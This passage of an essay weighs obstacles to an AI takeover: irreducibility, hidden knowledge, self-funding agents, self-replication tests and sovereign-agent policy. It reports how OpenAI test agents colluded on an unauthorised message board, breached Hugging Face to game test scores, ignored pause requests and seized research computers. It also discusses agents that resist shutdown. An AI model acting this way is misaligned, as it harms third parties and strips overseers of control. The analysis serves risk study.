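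In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) is not convinced that any company has a workable alternative to letting AI take charge. He thinks most companies dislike the idea, but that every other plan he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments, should decide how fast to develop frontier AI. An assembly could give a slowdown more legitimacy, but governments would still have to enforce its decisions on companies and on one another.

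A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that it amounts to subjugation by AI. If a few owners give the orders and AI systems carry them out, those owners rule over other people. If nobody can change course because every company and country fears falling behind, it isn't obvious that anyone rules. Mowshowitz's earlier test, whether people could give an order and expect it to be obeyed, helps separate these cases. Humanity would be subjugated in the sense used here only if people jointly tried to overrule AI systems on something important and failed.

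This argument therefore doesn't refute Ball's March claim, which was only about AI systems that set out to take over. The distinction matters less to someone who has lost all influence, but it matters a great deal for policy, because better alignment research could prevent an AI revolt but would not make a government dependent on its citizens again. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places most of the remedies outside the laboratory, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's basic needs.

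### What people have delegated so far

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, distinguishes between conversations in which people hand over a task and those in which they work on it with the model. In August 2025 people handed over the task in 49 per cent of conversations. By November the share had fallen to 45 per cent, so delegation did not rise steadily even among these enthusiastic users. The figures also give equal weight to a request to fix a spreadsheet and a request to choose a career.

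*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, addresses the question more directly. They used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They found the potential for severe harm of this kind in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It was more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and it had grown over time. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, which gives companies a commercial reason not to discourage them.

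A rate below one in a thousand can still affect many people when hundreds of millions use chatbots. But the study measured risky conversations and did not follow users afterward. Its results also don't show whether people are losing influence over governments or companies, which could happen even if every user remained independent.

The best-known political case is more symbolic than real. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would be minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so a human politician remained accountable. Only detailed records of how often officials overruled Diella would show who was actually making the decisions.

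Employment figures are also hard to interpret. The unexpectedly low unemployment that Ball cited at Harvard counts against confident forecasts of rapid change, but it is weaker evidence about the final outcome. In the simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human work more valuable and collapse only as the last human tasks disappear, so high wages would not rule out the loss of power they fear.

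Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. These could still mislead, since a manager who approves every AI recommendation would count as a human decision-maker. A better test would be whether organisations that rely on AI can still overrule it, or do without it for a month, and tolerate the consequences.

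## Can thinking replace experiments and hidden knowledge?

Two of Ball's four obstacles, unpredictable systems and hidden knowledge, rest on the idea that even an extremely intelligent AI would have to wait for the rest of the world. That idea has a lot of truth in it, but how much the wait protects people depends mostly on how long it lasts.

### A pattern that nobody can outrun

Wolfram's favourite example of computational irreducibility is a pattern that anyone can draw on squared paper. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that take their colours from a fixed rule. The top row is white except for one black square. The colour of each square in the next row depends on three squares in the row above, the one directly over it and that square's left and right neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left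 neighbour is black, the new square is black only when both of the others are white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, and without the white squares at either end, the first six rows are:

```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
```

There are 256 rules of this kind, and this is number 30. Wolfram found it in 1981 by having a computer try them all. Most of the pattern it produces looks random, though he had expected simple rules to produce simple patterns. Nobody can "outrun" rule 30, as Wolfram puts it in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, an essay looking back on his 2002 book. To learn the colour of the middle square in row one million, you have to work through the rows above it.

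Many processes do have shortcuts. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of bacteria that each divide in two every generation. Counting the new bacteria one at a time takes more than a billion additions over 30 generations. Doubling the total each generation takes 30 steps, and someone who knows that the answer is 2³⁰ needs even fewer.

Wolfram believes most complicated processes are more like rule 30. He thinks brains, hurricanes and rule 30 all perform equally sophisticated computations, so a brain or an AI cannot systematically predict what the others will do in fewer steps than they take themselves. This is a conjecture, and Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram offers no formal proof and never makes clear what counts as the same number of steps.

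Even if the conjecture is true, it limits only how many steps can be skipped, not how quickly each one can be done. A computer can draw rule 30 far faster than a person with a pencil. Ball's dry planet is harder because an exact simulation would have to follow every raindrop and grain of sand, and no computer could plausibly do that faster than the planet itself would change.

Wolfram also insists that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. In Rule 30, for example, every row from the third on begins with two black squares and a white one. Scientists have mostly studied such pockets. Wolfram's answer to the title question of *Can AI Solve Science?* is a firm no, but he expects AI to help find more of them.

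For that essay he trained a small neural network on 32 million examples of another cellular automaton. The network continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly, but was often only "vaguely right" about the complicated parts. The experiment is weak evidence about what current AI systems can do, because they can write a program that applies the rule. The program would get every square right, though it would still have to work through every step.

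### The debate between Wolfram and Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Ball calls it the best debate he has ever heard about existential risk from AI. According to the hosts' summary in *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky made his usual case, and Wolfram accepted that AI might pose risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

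According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram also said that he had long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. People do live among many processes that they cannot predict, such as hurricanes, but Yudkowsky is worried about a system that, unlike a hurricane, steers towards a goal. He and Soares make this point with their chess comparison in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of their book's online supplement.

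A listener's post, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, describes the first hour as frustrating because Wolfram kept asking what words such as "wanting" mean. Wolfram later considered how training might give an AI unintended goals. Near the end he told Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, because they had different intuitions. One commenter complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility even though Yudkowsky's argument might not depend on it.

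The commenter was probably right, because an AI could beat people without predicting everything. Irreducibility may even support Yudkowsky on another point, because if nobody can know what a complicated program will do without running it, developers cannot check in advance how an AI will behave in every situation.

### Steering without exact prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi shows that irreducibility rules out prediction only if we demand what no science achieves, such as perfect precision or an unlimited time horizon. He cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring squares of cellular automata into larger blocks. Some patterns that had seemed irreducible then followed a much simpler rule and could be predicted.

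But the blurred picture is not always useful. In one of the examples, the simpler rule turns everything white, so the prediction is correct but contains almost no information. A rough forecast helps only if it keeps the information that matters for the decision. A rough map of Ball's planet would not show someone building a watermill where the stream will run.

People also cope with unpredictable systems by correcting their mistakes. Suppose a random gust pushes a boat one metre left or right every minute. After 100 minutes, an unsteered boat will typically be about ten metres off course, because the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of gusts. A sailor who corrects after every gust stays within about a metre of the course without predicting any of them.

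So even if an AI could not predict the world exactly, Ball cannot conclude that it could not control it. However, the sailor has to see the drift, respond quickly and survive each error. Some steps in a takeover would give an AI no chance to correct a mistake, so it would need a good prediction before taking them.

Ball's argument is stronger for predictions far into the future. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow quickly. If they double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Peter Bauer and two colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2015 that weather forecasts had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Computers had become vastly more powerful over the same period.

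A reader who commented on *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* made the opposite argument, that intelligence gives a bigger advantage the more complex a field is. This is true only up to a point. A genius has no advantage at noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly, or in a fair lottery. Intelligence helps most in between, where there are patterns that most people miss. Politics and war probably belong there, though both also involve a lot of luck.

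Forecasting competitions give some idea of how much better than people an AI might be. They usually use the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. The score punishes overconfidence. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters who are both right on six days out of ten. The one who is always 60 per cent confident scores 0.24, while the one who is always 90 per cent confident scores 0.33, which is worse than guessing. (He uses a version of the score that doubles both figures.)

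The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 it reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. The comparison is more than a year old, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

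Matching the best human forecasters would not show that an AI could control events, because forecasting questions are about things the forecaster can't influence, such as whether an economic figure will rise. Superforecasters are already much better at answering them than most people, and their skill hasn't made them powerful.

### How much waiting slows a fast thinker

Correcting mistakes takes feedback, which comes only as fast as events in the world happen. This is a better argument for Ball's position than irreducibility, and it can be roughly quantified.

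The blogger's alien mind in a data centre would do 274 years of thinking a day, 1,000 times as much as a team of 100 scientists. The speed estimate is crude because it compares how fast models write with how fast people read. Each of the 10,000 copies would also do only ten days' worth of thinking a day, so the full benefit applies only to work the copies can divide among themselves.

Suppose, generously, that all the thinking in a project does run 1,000 times faster, but a share *s* of the original time consists of waiting for physical experiments that run no faster than before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

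1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The project runs only about 5 times faster if 20 per cent of it must wait for experiments, and about 48 times faster if 2 per cent must.

| Share of the time spent waiting for experiments | Overall speed-up | Time for a project that used to take ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 2 years |
| 2% | 48 times | 11 weeks |
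| 0.2% | 334 times | 11 days |
| None | 1,000 times | 4 days |

If waiting takes up 20 per cent of the time, even infinitely fast thinking would only raise the speed-up from 4.98 to 5. Thinking faster would then add almost nothing unless it also reduced the waiting. But finishing in 11 weeks instead of ten years would be alarming enough, so Ball's argument depends on waiting remaining a large share of the time.

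Automated laboratories, which Ball himself promotes, would make it smaller. If a project needs 100 experiments that each take a week, running them one after another takes nearly two years. A laboratory that can run them all at once needs a week, but only if no experiment depends on another's result. If each one builds on the one before, the project still takes nearly two years, however many robots the laboratory has.

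Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Imagine a machine with 1,000 parts, one of which is faulty. Testing the parts one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. An engineer who can test half of the remaining parts together each time needs only about ten. No amount of intelligence could reliably find the faulty part with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

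### Mathematics and biology

Mathematics needs no physical experiments, so almost no research time is spent waiting for them. AI has made rapid progress there. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

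In early October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, chosen from about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. That means it fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

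These results are evidence that machines can think as well as people about hard abstract problems. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram called irreducibility the ultimate reason that mathematics is hard, and thought neural networks were not good at dealing with it, at least without computing tools. That judgement now looks wrong. But the results do not contradict Ball, who expects machines to become more intelligent than people and questions what they could do with that intelligence.

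Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a slightly faster method for a calculation called the Fourier transform, which he does not expect anyone to use soon. He also thinks that people who dwell on the lack of uses misunderstand mathematics, because people usually find applications for new ideas later. Those applications will often have to be built and tested, which adds a delay after the proof.

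AI progress in biology has been slower because it depends on laboratory work, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explained. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* warns that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, since a better score may not make a model more useful in the real world.

OpenAI has since reported laboratory results in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). Its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 designed proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

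If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding its target, a laboratory has to test 26 of them to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one that binds. At 1 per cent it would have to test about 300. A model that designs better proteins saves a lot of laboratory work, but nobody knows which of the 26 will bind until someone tests them. Even a protein that binds can be useless as a medicine, and finding that out takes much longer than the first test.

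These two fields fit Ball's account fairly well, since AI has advanced fastest where it can check its own answers. But they don't show how much waiting a takeover would involve. An AI that needed a new technology would have to run experiments, as biologists do, while one that relied on persuasion or existing software would get feedback in minutes.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Hayek originally made his argument about knowledge as a case against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) observed that much useful knowledge is not scientific but concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. Each person knows a little of this, but a central planner sees only statistics, which leave out the details that matter and arrive too late to be useful.

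Ball's example is TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. An outsider could steal its secrets, but would still need practice to learn its engineers' unwritten skills and time to build a working organisation.

Hayek's essay also contains an argument against Ball. Hayek admired prices because they let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Similarly, most companies that use TSMC's chips don't know how to make them. An AI with money could also buy chips, or rent computers that contain them, without learning any of TSMC's secrets. This works only while TSMC's staff keep making and selling chips, so an AI that planned to do without people would eventually need their knowledge.

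An AI that worked in every office and factory would also have local knowledge that Hayek's planner lacked. It would see idle machines and half-empty ships directly, and its copies could share the details instead of summarising them as statistics. Ball's argument is strongest against an AI that has to learn about the economy from outside.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* grants that some knowledge exists only in people and institutions, but argues that secrets leak. Soviet intelligence had at least eight spies in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. In 2025, nine TSMC engineers were caught photographing confidential details of the company's newest chip process. People also give secrets away. In a 2026 survey the blogger cites, 48 per cent of employees admitted putting sensitive company or customer information into AI chatbots.

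The Manhattan Project also shows that stolen secrets cannot replace industrial work. Soviet scientists had detailed information about the American bomb in 1945 but did not test their own until August 1949. They still had to build an industry to produce the fissile material. Spying probably saved them a year or two.

Even a company that already has the knowledge cannot transfer it to a new site quickly. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, with help from experienced staff from Taiwan. Much of the delay came from construction, not teaching, but an AI would also have to get its factories built.

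*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI advice could make up for a lack of practical experience. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This fits Ball's view that some skills are hard to pass on in words.

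The AI's help may still have been useful. If the two groups were about equal in size, a trial this small would usually miss an increase in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. The models tested are also well over a year old, and the results might differ for trained scientists or for an AI that controlled the equipment itself.

Ball's best answer to his critics is that an AI that stole a company's documents still couldn't do the company's work without practising on real machines and materials. It would make expensive mistakes along the way, which people could notice. This makes it very unlikely that an AI could develop new industrial technology overnight. The need for practice offers much less protection over ten or 20 years, especially if companies install AI in their laboratories and factories.

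## Could an AI pay its way and escape human oversight?

The other two obstacles Ball thought would stop a takeover are money and human oversight, and by September he had less confidence in both. An AI agent that could cover its own costs would have time to try other things, so it matters whether agents can earn that much and how quickly people notice and stop the ones that misbehave.

### The cost of staying on

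Anyone can copy an ordinary program at almost no cost, but a large AI model needs so much computation that somebody has to pay for chips, electricity and cooling for as long as it runs. In Hyperdimensional, Ball called this cost "the sole intrinsic thing" that keeps agents from copying themselves without limit. People would have to impose most other limits through laws and institutions.

Running costs limit the number of ownerless agents, but they don't prevent a few from existing. They also limit only agents that have to pay them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's computers and paid nothing.

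Ball expects some agents to do odd jobs on freelance websites. He thinks so many would compete for this work that pay would fall until they earned barely enough to keep running, and that many would turn to crime because it can pay better. He has no firm view on what the balance between honest work and crime would be.

Honest work might be even less promising for an ownerless AI agent than Ball suggests. A company that wants a task done can usually rent a similar AI model and sue the supplier if something goes wrong. An ownerless agent would need to offer something extra, such as a good reputation or unusual data. It would face less competition in criminal markets, because reputable AI companies try not to sell criminal services. If so, Ball's plan to let agents trade lawfully would give them less reason to stay honest than he hopes.

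Cheaper computing would not necessarily help either. It would make it easier for an AI agent to survive, but it would also let every competitor charge less. Qu, Zhao and colleagues, whose definition of a self-sovereign agent Ball uses, mention one model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, according to its developer.

### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

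1. The agent can carry out long tasks with software tools, but a person supplies its accounts and computing power. It stops when that person withdraws them.
2. The agent's expected income covers its running costs. It still depends on one host, which can switch it off however much money it has.
3. The agent can continue on other computers if one host shuts it down, so no single company can easily stop it.
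4. The agent also changes its methods when markets or the rules of online platforms change.

An agent therefore does not escape oversight just by earning money, because at the second level money does not make it harder to switch off.

At the third level Qu and colleagues describe, a group of agents survives if new copies start up faster than people shut down old ones. People don't have to catch every copy at once to stop the group, because it will shrink as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. They could do this by acting more quickly or by making it harder to rent computing power without a responsible person's name on the account.

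The paper calls self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but lists four remaining problems. Researchers have mostly tested agents on separate tasks, so there is little evidence that one could stay profitable for months in a real market. Many online platforms check identities and ban automated accounts. Criminals could trick an agent into giving away its money or secrets. An agent that keeps revising its own methods may also make them worse, for example by reacting too strongly to a few good days.

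The first problem is a large gap in the argument, since a self-sovereign agent differs from an ordinary one in that it earns a steady income. The second might ease if businesses started to welcome AI customers, and Ball's proposed identity system would help honest agents gain that acceptance.

### Evidence on earning money

Among other evidence, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture. They take its results to show that agents can cover their costs on some tasks. But when Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects to a standard a client would accept. An agent might still make money on those few, but it would disappoint nearly all its customers.

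Qu and colleagues also mention a developer who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is one person's account of his own project, and a week is too short to show that the income would last.

Business simulations gave mixed results. In February 2025 the start-up Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business with $500 to start. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But every model had some runs in which it got confused and the business failed. An average can hide such failures, which would put an end to an agent that had to cover its own costs.

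Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in spring 2025, when Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Most of those customers were Anthropic staff having fun, and professional fraudsters would be more determined.

These results are all more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since then, so they are poor evidence of what agents can earn now. They also leave out much of the difficulty, because people set up the businesses, provided the money and dealt with anything that required a legal identity.

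### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests models on separate parts of self-replication with 20 groups of tasks. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model had more than a 50% chance of success in 15 of the groups, or in 9 with only the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

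In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. It still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. A model that can do most of the steps separately may fail when it has to do all of them in order while companies try to stop it. But because success rates have risen so quickly, the institute's 2025 assessment is a weak guide to whether an attempt would succeed at the end of 2026.

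### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact through an unauthorised message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

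The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. OpenAI's technical report says they also downloaded four private code repositories and saw some internal data, but that OpenAI's customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

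The dates in two OpenAI documents, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that the trouble had started much earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving notes for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | Caused unusual activity on OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to a hacking test but decided that the test need not stop |
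| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI repaired the service, tightened its security and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Regained contact with one another and access to the internet | The tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it |
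| 19–21 July | Gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents the next day and disclosed this on 21 July |

OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. During its investigation, OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords and access keys and asked the company to cancel them. It made the connection when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

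OpenAI had its first security alert 22 days before it began to stop the tests, but the people who received the warnings did not understand how serious they were. One team saw the agents exchanging messages in May and a different team handled the failure in July. The leaders of the July response did not realise what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

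Regaining control was much faster than recognising the problem. Within about a day of the alert on 19 July, OpenAI had started to shut down the tests and contain the damage. It later isolated the research model's weights so that nobody could run the model freely. Luck may also have helped, since many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

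OpenAI could act quickly because the agents, as Ball pointed out, had not copied their weights elsewhere or tried to get other computing power. The incident is strong evidence that a leading AI company can fail for weeks to notice what its agents are doing. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop agents that had moved beyond their developer's reach, and it provides none about whether agents can support themselves.

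It also offers some support for Ball's argument about hidden knowledge. Many of the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers but did not submit them, because they wrongly thought OpenAI would also check how they got the answers. The agents attacked another company partly because of this mistake, and the attack gained them nothing.

The group's organisation was impressive but untidy. Agents divided up the work, and one gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Within days the group had developed some of the hierarchy that Ball expects.

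Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. It could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. The records contained far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. People may increasingly have to rely on AI to explain what other AI systems have done, which is a problem if they can't trust the AI that explains it.

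Since the incident, OpenAI has isolated risky projects more carefully. CyberScoop reported that under the company's new rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. The automatic pause is a sensible response to what happened in June, when stopping the test depended on somebody deciding that the problem was serious enough. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) nevertheless described gaps that outside testers had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

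OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's normal settings. That is good news for users, but less reassuring about the period before release, when companies remove safeguards to find out what a new model can do.

### How to read the warning

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as if it were human. The objection has some force, because the word suggests a rebellion and these agents were trying to pass a test. But an agent can escape its makers' control without resenting them. OpenAI did not authorise the attack, and Hugging Face had to deal with it whatever the agents' reasons were.

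OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators suggested in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning. That is possible, since a more capable AI might attract less attention than agents that overloaded a service and set off several alerts. But other companies found similar problems soon afterwards, so people have had more than one chance to learn.

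Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The company found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. These cases show how easily an ordinary human mistake can remove a barrier that a whole test depends on. They are weaker evidence of whether people could detect an AI that was trying to hide.

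The public learned even later about an incident in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A government that doesn't know about a breach cannot look for further damage or protect the people affected, even if the company has already stopped the agent.

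None of the published accounts describes an agent that kept running where its developer could not stop it. On the evidence so far, the people overseeing these agents have been poor at preventing and recognising such incidents but good at ending them. In a takeover attempt, an AI that went unnoticed for long enough could reach the point where people could no longer switch it off.

### Agents that never stop

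In autumn 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a report on this danger, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described the main worry as agents "that never stop", more than agents that go wrong during a task.

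*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog written by an AI agent, summarizes the report in detail. According to the post, the report distinguishes between persistent and sovereign agents. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent has a fixed goal that it could finish, while a sovereign agent seeks its own survival indefinitely. The agents in the summer's incidents had narrow goals, so they were not sovereign.

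In the report, an agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself running and change its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds the ability to acquire resources, increase its numbers, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The report warns, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon".

This definition is narrower than the one Ball borrowed. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep the main goals their developers gave them, because they consider agents that choose their own goals a separate and poorly understood problem. A translation agent that paid its own bills and never changed its purpose could be self-sovereign by their definition but not sovereign by CNAS's. People who disagree about how soon such agents will arrive may therefore have different kinds of agent in mind.

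The blog's own agent is far from either kind. It runs without constant supervision and says it edited part of its own job description, but a man called Steve owns the server and pays the electricity bill.

According to Hermes, CNAS recommends that AI companies test for sovereign agents and that lawmakers require those companies to report incidents. It also wants Congress to make people who release such agents liable for the harm the agents cause. Mandatory reporting would have helped in the Medicare case, and it would be useful even if no sovereign agent ever appeared.

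Liability is harder to judge. It would give companies a strong reason to keep control of their agents. But Qu and colleagues point out that it works only if someone can identify the person responsible, and that people who release agents out of ideology or malice may not care about being sued. It might be more likely to deter the wealthy people who told Ball they plan to release such agents, because they have a lot to lose and have already identified themselves to him.

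Another option is to give the agent a limited legal status, like that of a company. Courts could then fine it or require it to carry insurance. Qu and colleagues warn that people could use such agents to avoid blame for their own actions, so they would also keep the humans who profit from an agent liable. They also want the authorities to be able to freeze an agent's money. An agent that lost its funds would soon have trouble paying for its computing power, so the running costs that Ball describes give the authorities a useful way to control it.

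In his September essay, Ball considers a harsher idea, under which a serious crime by one ownerless agent could cost every ownerless agent running the same model its access to the legal economy. He thinks this might encourage AI systems to make the successors they design law-abiding. He treats it as a thought exercise and adds that the threshold would have to be much higher than a single crime. The idea also conflicts with his case against a complete ban because, like a ban, it would push honest agents towards crime.

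CNAS's model for a response is the Conficker Working Group, in which companies and researchers worked together in 2009 against the Conficker computer worm. The group largely prevented the worm's makers from using the machines it had infected, but millions of computers remained infected for years. People might similarly limit the damage from ownerless agents without ever removing them all. AI agents would be more adaptable than Conficker, but they would need far more computing power, which should make them easier to find.

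### From a living to a fortune

Qu and colleagues concede that governments and cloud companies can make such agents rarer, but they think such control affects "prevalence, not existence". They add that even a few agents could do great harm, as early computer viruses did. That is a fair reason not to ignore rare agents, but it doesn't answer Ball's March argument, because numbers and wealth matter much more in a takeover than in a crime.

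Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire people for physical jobs, so an AI with enough money would not need a robot to get something built or moved. But hiring people would make it harder for the AI to stay hidden, because workers talk, payments leave records, and some employees will go to the police if they suspect something is wrong.

An AI that gained its wealth openly, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, would avoid many of these problems, because banks and regulators would see nothing illegal to stop. The law could still let people freeze its assets, which would protect them as long as they could manage without the AI.

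One reader of Ball's September essay was angry that someone at an AI company would call ownerless agents inevitable, as if the companies had no choice about what they build. Ball also thinks no regulation can prevent these agents, and he suggests that society might want more models with freely available weights to help people defend themselves. That would also give ownerless agents more models to run on, and no company could refuse them service. Even if some ownerless agents are inevitable, AI companies still have a lot of influence over how capable the first ones will be, through which models they release and how well they guard the rest.

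## Could an AI kill everyone and survive without people?

An AI with money and no owner could do a lot of harm without coming close to ending the human species. Eradicating humanity would require different things of an AI than enslaving it, though Ball's March essay dismissed both in the same sentence. To eradicate humanity, an AI would have to reach every group of people and then keep its own machines running without human help.

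### From catastrophe to extinction

Mass death, the collapse of civilisation and extinction are different outcomes, though people often talk about them as if they were the same. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the 14th century, but Europe's states and trade survived. Civilisation collapses when the survivors can no longer run the institutions and technology they relied on. Their descendants may rebuild these, which is impossible after extinction.

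*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) maintains that a prediction of extinction needs its own argument. People live in many places and conditions, and some of them would adapt even to a terrible disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why all attempts to intervene, survive and recover would fail. Evidence that AI could cause a financial crash or a regional war doesn't show that they would.

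The arithmetic shows how wide the gap is. For comparison, the Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population.

| Share of 8 billion people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
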